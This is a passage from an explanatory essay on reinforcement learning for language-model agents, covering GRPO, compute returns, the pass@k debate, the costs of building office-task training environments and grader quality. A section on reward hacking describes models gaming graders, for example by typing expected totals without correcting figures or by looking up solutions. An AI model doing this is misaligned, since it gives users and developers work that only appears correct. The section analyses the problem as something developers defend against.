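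The evidence is best for English web text, encyclopedia facts, mathematics and code, and thin for other languages and specialised professional subjects. None of these studies tested whether rewritten text helps an agent complete an office task. A model can turn a finished budget report into a plausible account of how somebody prepared it, but it would have to invent the rejected figures and the phone call that explained a discrepancy. A spreadsheet check could confirm that the invented steps lead to the right total, but not that an accountant would have taken them.

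## How does reinforcement learning produce training signal, and does it keep paying?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task and a grader scores the result. The score gives evidence of whether the model's steps worked, which is missing when a model invents an account of how somebody prepared a budget report. The developer needs tasks and graders instead of records of people at work, and can generate as many attempts as its compute allows. How far this makes up for a shortage of text depends on how much the model learns from each attempt, and on whether it can learn anything it hadn't already learned in pretraining.

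### A single training step

Many developers use GRPO, an algorithm from DeepSeek, or something close to it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a method of this kind, which repeats five operations:

1. The training program gives the model a task, such as a mathematics problem.
2. The model makes a group of attempts. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
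3. A grader scores each attempt, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.
4. The program calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
5. The program adjusts the parameters so that tokens from above-average attempts become more likely and tokens from below-average attempts become less likely. It limits the size of each change to keep training stable.

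Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at a task and two succeed. The average score is 2/64, or about 0.031, and the standard deviation is √(0.031 × 0.969), or about 0.174. The advantages are

success: (1 − 0.031) ÷ 0.174 ≈ +5.6

failure: (0 − 0.031) ÷ 0.174 ≈ −0.18

The update therefore strengthens each success about 31 times as much as it weakens each failure. A solution the model found only twice can become common after enough such updates. If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 succeed, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

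Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent makes an error in a budget report, corrects it and reaches the right total, the update reinforces both the error and the correction. Only averaging over many attempts separates the useful steps from the useless ones.

### Tasks at the edge of ability

A model learns most from a task that it completes about half the time. The last column of this table gives the most information, in bits, that one score from the grader can convey. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

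| Successes in 64 attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Information per attempt (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +5.6 | −0.18 | 0.2 |
| 32 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 62 | +0.18 | −5.6 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 0 | – | 0 |

Very hard tasks are a serious problem for RL because they produce little training signal. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 94% of groups of 64 attempts contain no success and so provide no signal. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that ordinary RL therefore teaches a model least from the problems it most needs to learn.

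Easy tasks waste compute too. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they left out groups of attempts with identical scores, and when they permanently dropped any problem the model had solved in at least 90% of its attempts. But an employer may want an agent to get a routine task right 99 times in 100. At that success rate, just over half of groups of 64 attempts contain no failure, so training the last few points of reliability takes a lot of compute.

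Developers therefore need new tasks throughout training, and harder ones as the model improves. The supply of tasks and graders can itself become a bottleneck.

### Information per unit of compute

Toby Ord compared RL with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Specifying one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from one token of text. The model learns less from each token as it gets better at predicting text, and Ord estimates that it learns about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

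An RL attempt with a pass-or-fail grader conveys at most one bit, however long it is. If the model writes 10,000 tokens before it gets a score, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, and pretraining conveys 30,000 times as much. Ord guesses that an agent needs about a million output tokens for the longest tasks that models could do half the time in 2025, which would raise the ratio to about 3 million. In the example with two successes in 64 attempts, the scores convey at most 13 bits in total. If each attempt has 10,000 tokens, pretraining on the same number of tokens would convey about 1.9 million bits.

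Ord gives reasons for caution. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and actual learning may fall short by different amounts in each kind of training. Bits also differ in value. Much of what a model learns from the web is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while a grader's score always concerns whether the task got done. Graders can also give partial credit. One that ran ten separate checks on a budget report could convey up to ten bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

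His comparison also assumes that the developer can choose between RL and fresh text. Once fresh text runs out, the alternatives to RL are training again on old text or on more rewrites of it, and both become less useful with repetition. RL may then be the better use of compute even if it teaches far less per token than new text would.

RL has clearly worked, which is puzzling given this comparison. Ord's explanation is that RL teaches a narrow skill in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about everything. DeepMind's game-playing systems became far better than people at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Ord expects models to improve most in the areas developers choose for RL and to gain fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. If he is right, developers will need tasks from each kind of work they want to automate.

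### What a larger RL budget buys

A second essay, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates how quickly the returns fall. It uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers). Both charts show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute to run the model, which lets it reason for longer, raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that RL compute has to grow about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute for running the model.

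A similar chart for the later model o3 gives the estimate some support. The score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased by four orders of magnitude. Straight lines drawn through the two sets of figures give a factor of about 4,000 to 7,500, so the estimate of 10,000 is only roughly right.

Ord then makes a rougher comparison with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Two earlier studies suggest that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. By Ord's conversion, that corresponds to a millionfold increase in RL compute.

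Poor returns from RL mattered less when it was a small part of total training compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for RL, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. The chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggests that RL used about as much compute as pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached that point.

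Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, scaling RL further greatly increases the total. Multiplying RL compute by 10 raises the total 5.5-fold, and multiplying it by 100 raises the total about fiftyfold. A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would raise the total just as much. By Ord's conversion, it would give a full step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while the hundredfold increase in RL would give about a third of a step. But the increase in pretraining would also require ten times as much text, so a developer that has already used up the stock might have no better option than RL.

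Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), argues that all of this depends on a few charts. It accepts that longer reasoning is often a cheaper way to improve a score than more RL, but notes that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its original charts and that Ord's slopes come from a small number of points. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL compute at the time, because RL was a small part of the total cost.

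Better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute required. Epoch AI notes that the method developed by Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO did on similar tests. If a frontier developer doubled the slope in Ord's chart, the 10,000-fold increase in compute would shrink to 100-fold. Nobody has publicly shown such an improvement at frontier scale, and Epoch AI says the two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable.

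Epoch AI's other reply is that long reasoning, which customers pay for each time they use a model, is getting cheaper. It estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Such figures may overstate the ability of small models, which often do better on benchmarks than in other work. Still, an agent that is too expensive to replace an office worker one year may be affordable two years later, without any new training text.

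The replies weaken Ord's numbers more than his general argument. Both sides agree that scores rise roughly with the logarithm of RL compute, so each further gain takes several times as much compute as the one before, but they disagree about how many times as much.

### Measured scaling curves

The largest published study of RL scaling gives a more detailed picture. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve:

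R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after RL with compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the success rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Their best method, ScaleRL, had an exponent B of about 2, so a developer gets half of the possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. In the middle of the curve, the score rises steadily each time compute doubles, much like the improvement Amodei described to Patel, so a developer at that stage would see steady progress even if the ceiling were close.

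The curves predicted larger runs well. One fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the success rate at 100,000. DeepSeek also used 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, but on older chips. Developers can therefore forecast the gains from an RL run before they pay for all of it, as they already do in pretraining.

Developers can also raise the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Longer attempts slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, and larger batches also raised it. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines how best to divide the compute that RL uses for sampling attempts.

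Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute, and its performance had a much higher ceiling. RL therefore works better with stronger pretraining. If a shortage of text holds pretraining back, it could also lower the ceiling for RL.

Each curve also assumes a fixed set of tasks. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on about 52,000 problems and measured success on 1,000 others from the same collection. Scores also rose on AIME, which is outside that collection but is still mathematics. The curves don't show how much a model would improve at preparing budget reports.

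### The pass@k dispute

If pretraining determines which problems a model can solve, RL can only make it solve them more often. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 92% chance over 256 attempts.

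The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model (the model before RL) solves each of 100 problems in 2% of its attempts. After RL, it solves 70 of them in 60% of its attempts and never solves the other 30. Its pass@1 score rises from 2% to 42%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve about 99 and the RL model only 70.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. They found that RL models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Results were similar in programming and in problems with pictures. In one training run,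 the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

With hundreds of attempts, a model could get some answers by luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. In one collection of school mathematics, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. Luck also matters less in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

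They also calculated how likely the base model was to write the RL model's solutions, and found that it was quite likely to. A comparison model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts they were given. In these experiments, RL made a model more reliable, and learning from a stronger model gave it new abilities.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result. A project called ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found new ways of solving problems that were beyond the base model. Their own largest run used about six times as many GPU-hours, but they measured success rates and did not test whether RL had made new problems solvable.

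### Evidence from 2026

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released RL models with the models they started from on physics and mathematics problems. A reasoning model scores zero on a problem if it reaches its token limit before answering, so RL can raise its score just by training it to finish sooner. Yang therefore divided each change in score into the parts due to finishing in time, answering correctly more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts.

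Finishing and reliability accounted for almost all of the change. Four of the models were trained from earlier models that often ran out of tokens. Finishing raised their physics scores by an average of 7.8 points, and reliability added 0.2. For the other 16 models, reliability added 3.2 points and finishing 0.2. Newly solved problems, minus those that only the earlier model could solve, added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

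The study included a later version of ProRL. On physics, that model's entire gain at the token limit used in its training came from finishing answers within the limit. This doesn't refute ProRL's results on the tasks it trained for, but it suggests that some apparently new abilities are really a result of tight token limits.

Yang's test favored RL in one way. It allowed only eight attempts, far fewer than the hundreds that Yue and colleagues allowed, so a problem that the earlier model would have solved on its fiftieth attempt counted as newly solved. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and just 3.5% still counted as newly solved after more attempts or a closer reading of the solutions. However, 18 of the 20 models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and all had already learned from long reasoning examples, which may leave RL less to add.

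Cai and colleagues got models to solve more problems by combining RL with a small amount of teaching. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed, then chose ten that it could solve only with difficulty and ten just beyond its reach at 256 attempts. The model learned to imitate a teacher's worked solutions, then underwent ordinary RL. They repeated this for three rounds with five models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while RL without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

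Some of that gain is distillation, so the experiment doesn't show that RL creates ability on its own. The result is still encouraging for developers short of data, because three rounds used solutions to only about 60 problems. If a few dozen examples of the right difficulty can start RL on tasks where the model would otherwise learn nothing, human experts might need to demonstrate much less than Patel expects. But the problems came from mathematics, where it is easy to find the ones a model can almost solve.

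Agents may also differ from models that only write answers, because they get new information as they work. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then that person's nationality. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of searching, the RL agent solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model 77. On questions that needed two independent searches, the RL agent solved 86 and the base model 82. Both solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems, which were not part of the training.

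The effect is small. Across both kinds of search question, the RL agent solved ten problems that the base model did not, and failed two that the base model solved. If RL had no effect on what the agent could solve, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also trained a model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training questions. That model solved 73 of the questions that needed sequential searches, fewer than the base model, so demonstrations alone do not always help.

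The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved but describes a common middle position, in which RL makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve and may teach it new behaviour near the edge of its ability. The 2026 experiments mostly fit this position, although the evidence is weaker for new behaviour than for reliability.

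### If the supply of text stops growing

If RL only brings out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, a developer without new text would have a nearly fixed set of problems that its models could solve, and more RL would eventually stop helping. But RL could still improve the models a lot before then. Yue and colleagues tested six RL algorithms and found that, with every one, the RL model's score with one attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts.

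Closing that gap would be valuable in office work. An employer can't use an agent that prepares the budget report correctly once in 20 attempts, unless someone can easily tell which attempt is right. An agent that gets it right 19 times in 20 could take over much of the work. If RL turned the first agent into the second, it would have added no new ability by the pass@k test, because both can produce a correct report given enough attempts.

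Greater reliability on short steps can also make long tasks possible. Suppose a task has 200 steps, every step has to be right, and errors are independent. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task about once in 28,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 13% of its attempts. This improvement would look like a new ability in a pass@k test of the whole task, but only like greater reliability in a test of each step. The numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can sometimes notice and correct errors. Still, this effect may partly explain why RL seems to add little on mathematics problems and more on long agent tasks.

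If RL can create new abilities, running out of text matters less. Compute and the supply of gradable tasks would then limit progress, and the agent's environment would provide information missing from the web, such as the error message from a failed program. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that developers may still need occasional help from people or stronger models when their own model fails every attempt at a task.

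I think the evidence supports relying on RL to make agents more reliable through 2028, but not to replace everything that more pretraining would have taught them. Better reliability is enough to weaken the case that a data shortage will cause a stall, because much of the gap between current agents and dependable office work probably consists of things they can already do sometimes.

How far this goes depends on whether skills learned in RL carry over to other work. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why AI might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described models that excel at everything developers put into a benchmark or training environment but still fail at other tasks. He thought this unlikely, because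 RL already produces some generalisation in practice. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, agreed with Millidge and added that poor judgement and an inability to check their own work well enough could continue to limit models. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten thought the answer depended on how far the present combination of network design and RL falls short of the best possible learner.

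## Can knowledge work be turned into training tasks?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can make an agent reliable at office work only if a developer has tasks that resemble the work and graders that score them correctly. Programmers produce much of this material at work, because they write tests for their code. Most other professions produce nothing similar, so someone has to build the tasks from scratch. If that is too slow, or impossible for much of office work, RL will be a poor substitute for training on more text.

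### An office task as an environment

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build RL environments or train models with them. One environment they describe is a copy of Excel. The agent receives a prompt with a table of raw data and instructions to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution.

The monthly budget report would take more work to set up. A builder would fill a folder with the month's files, including an outdated version of one, and plant an incorrect figure so that a total is wrong. The prompt would ask for the report without mentioning the error. The grader would open the finished file and check that every department's total is right, that the agent corrected the planted figure, and that the cells contain formulas instead of typed numbers. Once the copy of the spreadsheet program exists,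 it can support hundreds of tasks like this one.

Tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model, since it learns nothing through RL from a task on which every attempt gets the same score. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so builders need another person to check by solving it without seeing the answer.

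Writing a strategy memo is much harder to turn into a training task. No reference solution exists, the results may take a year to appear, and a good memo can fail through bad luck. Patel argues in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a training task has to be repeatable as well as checkable. The developer needs to run many attempts from the same starting point to find out which actions made the difference. Running 64 attempts at a strategy memo would take 64 identical companies, each following a different memo for a year.

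Patel thinks the need for repetition helps explain why agents have improved more slowly at operating websites than at programming. A grader can easily check whether an order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers avoid this problem by building copies of websites, but they can't copy a court case, an election or a young company's market.

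Developers can simulate parts of knowledge work. A model could play the other side in a negotiation, for example, but the agent being trained would then learn what works on that model, which may not work on an experienced buyer. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* presents a more general version of this objection from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed. They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world from experience.

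Another option is to divide a long task into steps and grade each one. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, 2026) suggests this for scientific experiments that take days. A grader could check whether a strategy memo uses the right sales figures and considers the main competitor. Those checks would catch careless work but would not show whether the strategy was good.

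Most office jobs include some tasks that have right answers, such as a manager's budget report, and others that don't, such as deciding which department to cut. An agent could therefore learn a large part of many jobs from training environments and still need a person for the rest.

### What a billion dollars buys

Mathematics and programming tasks came first, but Barber and Denain found that office workflows, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, had become a major area of growth. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Their interviewees put the price of most tasks at $200 to $2,000, so that budget would buy

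$1 billion ÷ $2,000 = 500,000 tasks, or

$1 billion ÷ $200 = 5 million tasks.

The software in which the agent works costs extra. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a copy of a simple website at about $20,000 and believe that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. If each copy supports 300 tasks, it adds about $70 per task for the simple website and $1,000 per task for the complex product. A developer that wants exclusive use of a task or environment pays four to five times as much.

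Training on the tasks can cost more than buying them. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost of the compute from the $15 that xAI charged for a million output tokens from Grok 4. They assumed 500,000 tokens per attempt, 64 attempts per task and five training runs that use the same task:

500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 × 64 × 5 = $2,400 per task

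At that rate, training on 500,000 tasks costs $1.2 billion and training on 5 million costs $12 billion. A $200 task with a faulty grader could waste $2,400 of compute, twelve times its price. Erdil and colleagues conclude that developers should buy fewer, better tasks. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks.

The estimate of $2,400 per task is uncertain. When it was published in August 2025, attempts at frontier tasks averaged around 100,000 tokens, and the 500,000 tokens it assumes was a forecast for a year later. At 100,000 tokens, the cost would be $480 per task and $240 million to $2.4 billion in total. xAI's price presumably includes a profit margin, so a developer's own cost would be lower. But agents now work on longer tasks, and an attempt of a million tokens would double the estimate to $4,800.

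Spending on tasks and expert data has grown quickly since then. Mercor, a former hiring platform that pays professionals to write tasks and judge models' answers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that came from AI developers, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Handshake, a job site for students, built a similar business from nothing in just over a year, according to Huxiu's *Handshake AI业务一年从零增长至10亿美元收入，转型成AI训练数据服务商* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that Micro1 grew fivefold in eight months, and Habertürk's *Snorkel AI, 3,5 milyar dolar değerlemeyle 350 milyon dolar yatırım aldı* describes a rise from $20 million a year at Snorkel AI.

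| Supplier | Yearly rate of gross revenue in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion in June, with $2.8 billion expected by the end of the year | 茄子 |
| Handshake (AI business) | about $1 billion | Huxiu |
| Micro1 | $500 million | Inc. Russia |
| Snorkel AI | $350 million | Habertürk |

These four companies together take in about $3.9 billion a year, not counting Mercor's expected growth. Some of that comes from selling other kinds of expert data, not environments. Most of the money goes to the experts. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that Mercor pays 60% to 70% of its revenue to contractors, and Handshake pays out a similar proportion.

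Total spending is harder to estimate because the table leaves out other suppliers and the developers' own data teams. *Feeding the machine* cites rough guesses from investors and people in the industry that put spending on all human data at more than $10 billion in 2025.

Even so, developers spend far more on compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on it in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, a rate of about $40 billion a year. The four suppliers' combined revenue is about 4% of what these two developers spend on compute. If money were the only constraint on getting more good tasks, the two developers could afford to buy several times as many.

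Suppliers can also sell the same task more than once, so a task that took an expert two days to write can improve several competing models. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese developers, who have reportedly bought the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Grading without a single right answer

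For work that has no reference solution, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good result. ChinaTalk describes how a supplier might train a model to make slide decks. The supplier would build a copy of PowerPoint, then hire management consultants and professional designers to write the rubric or grade sample decks. A model could then grade thousands of new decks against the rubric.

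Having experts grade every attempt would be impractical. With 64 attempts at each of 500,000 tasks, they would have 32 million results to grade, which would take 16 million hours at half an hour each. Expert grading is more practical for testing finished models. In OpenAI's GDPval test, for example, experts choose between a model's work and an experienced professional's.

In *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Will Brown, who leads applied research at Prime Intellect, explains how model judges can take over much of the grading. A judge sees the whole attempt and its consequences, and mistakes are easier to find in hindsight than to avoid. The developer can have several models examine the same attempt and look for errors they agree on. It can then turn the common errors into rubric questions, which cost much less to check in later attempts.

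Brown also recommends building tasks backwards from a known answer. A model picks a document, writes a question about it and records the answer. Other models confirm that the document supports the answer. The agent then gets only the question and has to find the document. A task builder could similarly take a correct budget report, alter one invoice and ask the agent why the totals no longer match. Grading the response requires no judgement about accounting because the altered invoice is already on record.

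In programming, AI developers can compare an agent's work with what happened in practice. Suppliers buy companies' code archives, which contain old bugs and the repairs that engineers made. The developer restores the code to its state before the repair, asks the agent to fix it and runs the tests. In other work, a grader can also use real outcomes, such as whether a customer reopened a complaint or an auditor later corrected a report. But these outcomes followed from what people did, so they can't show what would have happened after a different answer.

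Even where good tests exist, graders often disagree with experts. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, reports that on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the programs' maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accepted. A solution can pass every test and still be hard to read or cause trouble later. There is little reason to expect a rubric for a strategy memo to do better, although experts would also disagree with each other about which memo was best.

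### Reward hacking

A grader that makes random mistakes does less damage than one with a weakness the model can exploit. If a grader randomly passes 20% of bad reports and fails 10% of good ones, a good report scores 0.9 on average and a bad one 0.2. The difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect grader, so the training signal is weaker but still favours good reports. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes theoretical work which predicts that grader errors slow learning without changing the final result. If so, a developer could make up for the errors with more compute, though that may be optimistic even for random errors.

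It doesn't hold if the model finds a trick that always works. Suppose the grader checks only the totals, and the model learns to type in the expected totals without correcting the figures behind them. A bad report that uses this trick scores 1, while a good report without it averages 0.9, so training favours the trick. Even if the trick appears in only one attempt in a thousand, it will turn up about 640 times over 10,000 tasks with 64 attempts each, and most of those times the training update will make it more likely.

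Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. In programming tasks, a model might look up the solution online or find the actual fix in a later version of the code. One founder said that a grader takes "many many iterations" to get right. Builders have to watch models attempt the task, block the tricks they use, and test again.

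Models can help with this too. According to Brown, a model judge is often good at recognising a trick that a person would recognise, even when telling the agent not to cheat doesn't stop it from using the trick. Developers can also run small training experiments before a large run, because some tricks appear only once RL has started. The remaining danger is a result that looks right to every judge but is wrong. A confidently written strategy memo based on a plausible but mistaken view of the market could score highly thousands of times, and nobody would notice the mistake until a company followed the memo's advice.

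### Looking for records of real work

The web has few records of people at work. Programming is the main exception, because a large part of the job is writing code and the web holds enormous amounts of it. Reed compares training on what the web offers for most other jobs to learning chess from commentary without seeing the games.

Developers and their suppliers are trying several ways to get better records, and the most direct is to pay people to reconstruct their own work. Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, gives the example of a petroleum engineer who combines data from a well, old files and specialist software to decide what to do next. If a developer finds its agent weak at this kind of work, Handshake looks for people who have done the job. They recreate the files and software they used and write tasks with scoring criteria. According to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes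 and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*, OpenAI has reportedly done something similar, asking contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing confidential material.

Recording people at work should capture steps that they forget or never write down. In April 2026, Meta began recording mouse movements, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on its American employees' computers, according to TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption, as Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026) reports. Later in June, Meta halted the programme because employees' data had become visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta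 hits pause on AI training project* (2026).

It isn't clear whether the recordings were useful. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found contradictory accounts of whether they were used to train any model. Transformer reports that recordings of experts are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use directly. A recording shows which cells an accountant clicked, but not why she distrusted a figure. It also comes without a grader, so someone still has to pick out the separate tasks from hours of activity and decide what counted as success.

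Company archives are easier to convert, at least for software. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired defunct start-ups just for their code. Emails, spreadsheets and successive drafts could be used the same way for office work, and a failed company presumably has plenty of them. But its files may contain customers' private information, and they seldom include an equivalent of software tests to show which draft was right.

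Developers' richest source of training tasks may be the records they already have of what customers ask their agents to do. Brown suggests using these logs to identify common tasks and build environments around them. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a developer's compute goes to serving customers, and he complains that this work teaches the models almost nothing. If developers could train on it, every office that used an agent would supply realistic tasks and evidence of where the agent went wrong. However, many companies would refuse to share these records, and a customer who corrects a report without telling the agent leaves no record of the mistake.

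### Who builds the tasks?

Peter McIntyre, who builds training environments, thinks the supply of experts is the limit. For example, tasks that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions have to come from people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and he says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He told Transformer that a company that tries to grow too quickly will "just produce slop".

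Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees see a different constraint. One founder said that experts are not very hard to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. For example, contractors may have a chatbot write the task or submit a solution that nobody has verified. The two views probably reflect different fields, since some specialties have only a few hundred people while accounting has millions.

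A rough calculation suggests that ordinary expertise is not scarce in total. Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business. At an assumed $100 an hour, that buys 40,000 hours of work a day. If a task takes ten hours to write and check, Mercor alone could produce 4,000 tasks a day, or about 1.5 million a year. This estimate is too high because contractors also do other work, but even a quarter of it would be hundreds of thousands of tasks a year.

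Models now also do parts of the work of making training tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project that turned software changes into tasks automatically. From 450,000 proposed changes, it kept those that included tests and passed several other filters. A model wrote the installation instructions, and the program then ran the tests. At least one test had to fail before the change, and all of the failing tests had to pass afterwards. The process produced 21,336 tasks, a little under 5% of the proposed changes. A related method creates bugs on purpose in working code and keeps each one that makes a test fail. It can produce many tasks from one program without relying on engineers' real mistakes.

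Models can write the copies of office applications used in training tasks. Patel expects models to improve rapidly at operating computers once they can write these copies accurately. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many environment builders already have a model produce "a buggy website which isn't useful". That was early in the year's growth, and models have become better programmers since. ChinaTalk suggests that a developer that waits long enough might use GPT-6 Astra to build a slide-making environment instead of buying one.

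The suppliers expect to need both experts and automation. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that all valuable training data would involve people for the foreseeable future and would also need automated methods. Handshake is developing an automatic grader. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Those salaries exclude contractors, who appear to cost Mercor more than the models do, at about $1.5 billion a year. Mercor had about 400 full-time staff in the summer of 2026, and even if they earned $500,000 each, three times their pay would be $600 million a year.

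Automation will probably speed up building software and producing variations on a task much more than writing graders. A model that can't do a job well has trouble judging whether another model has, unless it can work backwards from a known answer. Experts would then spend most of their time deciding what good work is, which takes far fewer hours per task than building everything by hand.

### Does practice in one field carry over to others?

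If practice transfers well from one job to another, developers can train agents on the jobs that are easiest to turn into tasks, and the agents will improve at the rest. If it doesn't, every occupation needs its own training environments, and agents will improve slowly, if at all, at work that developers can't simulate.

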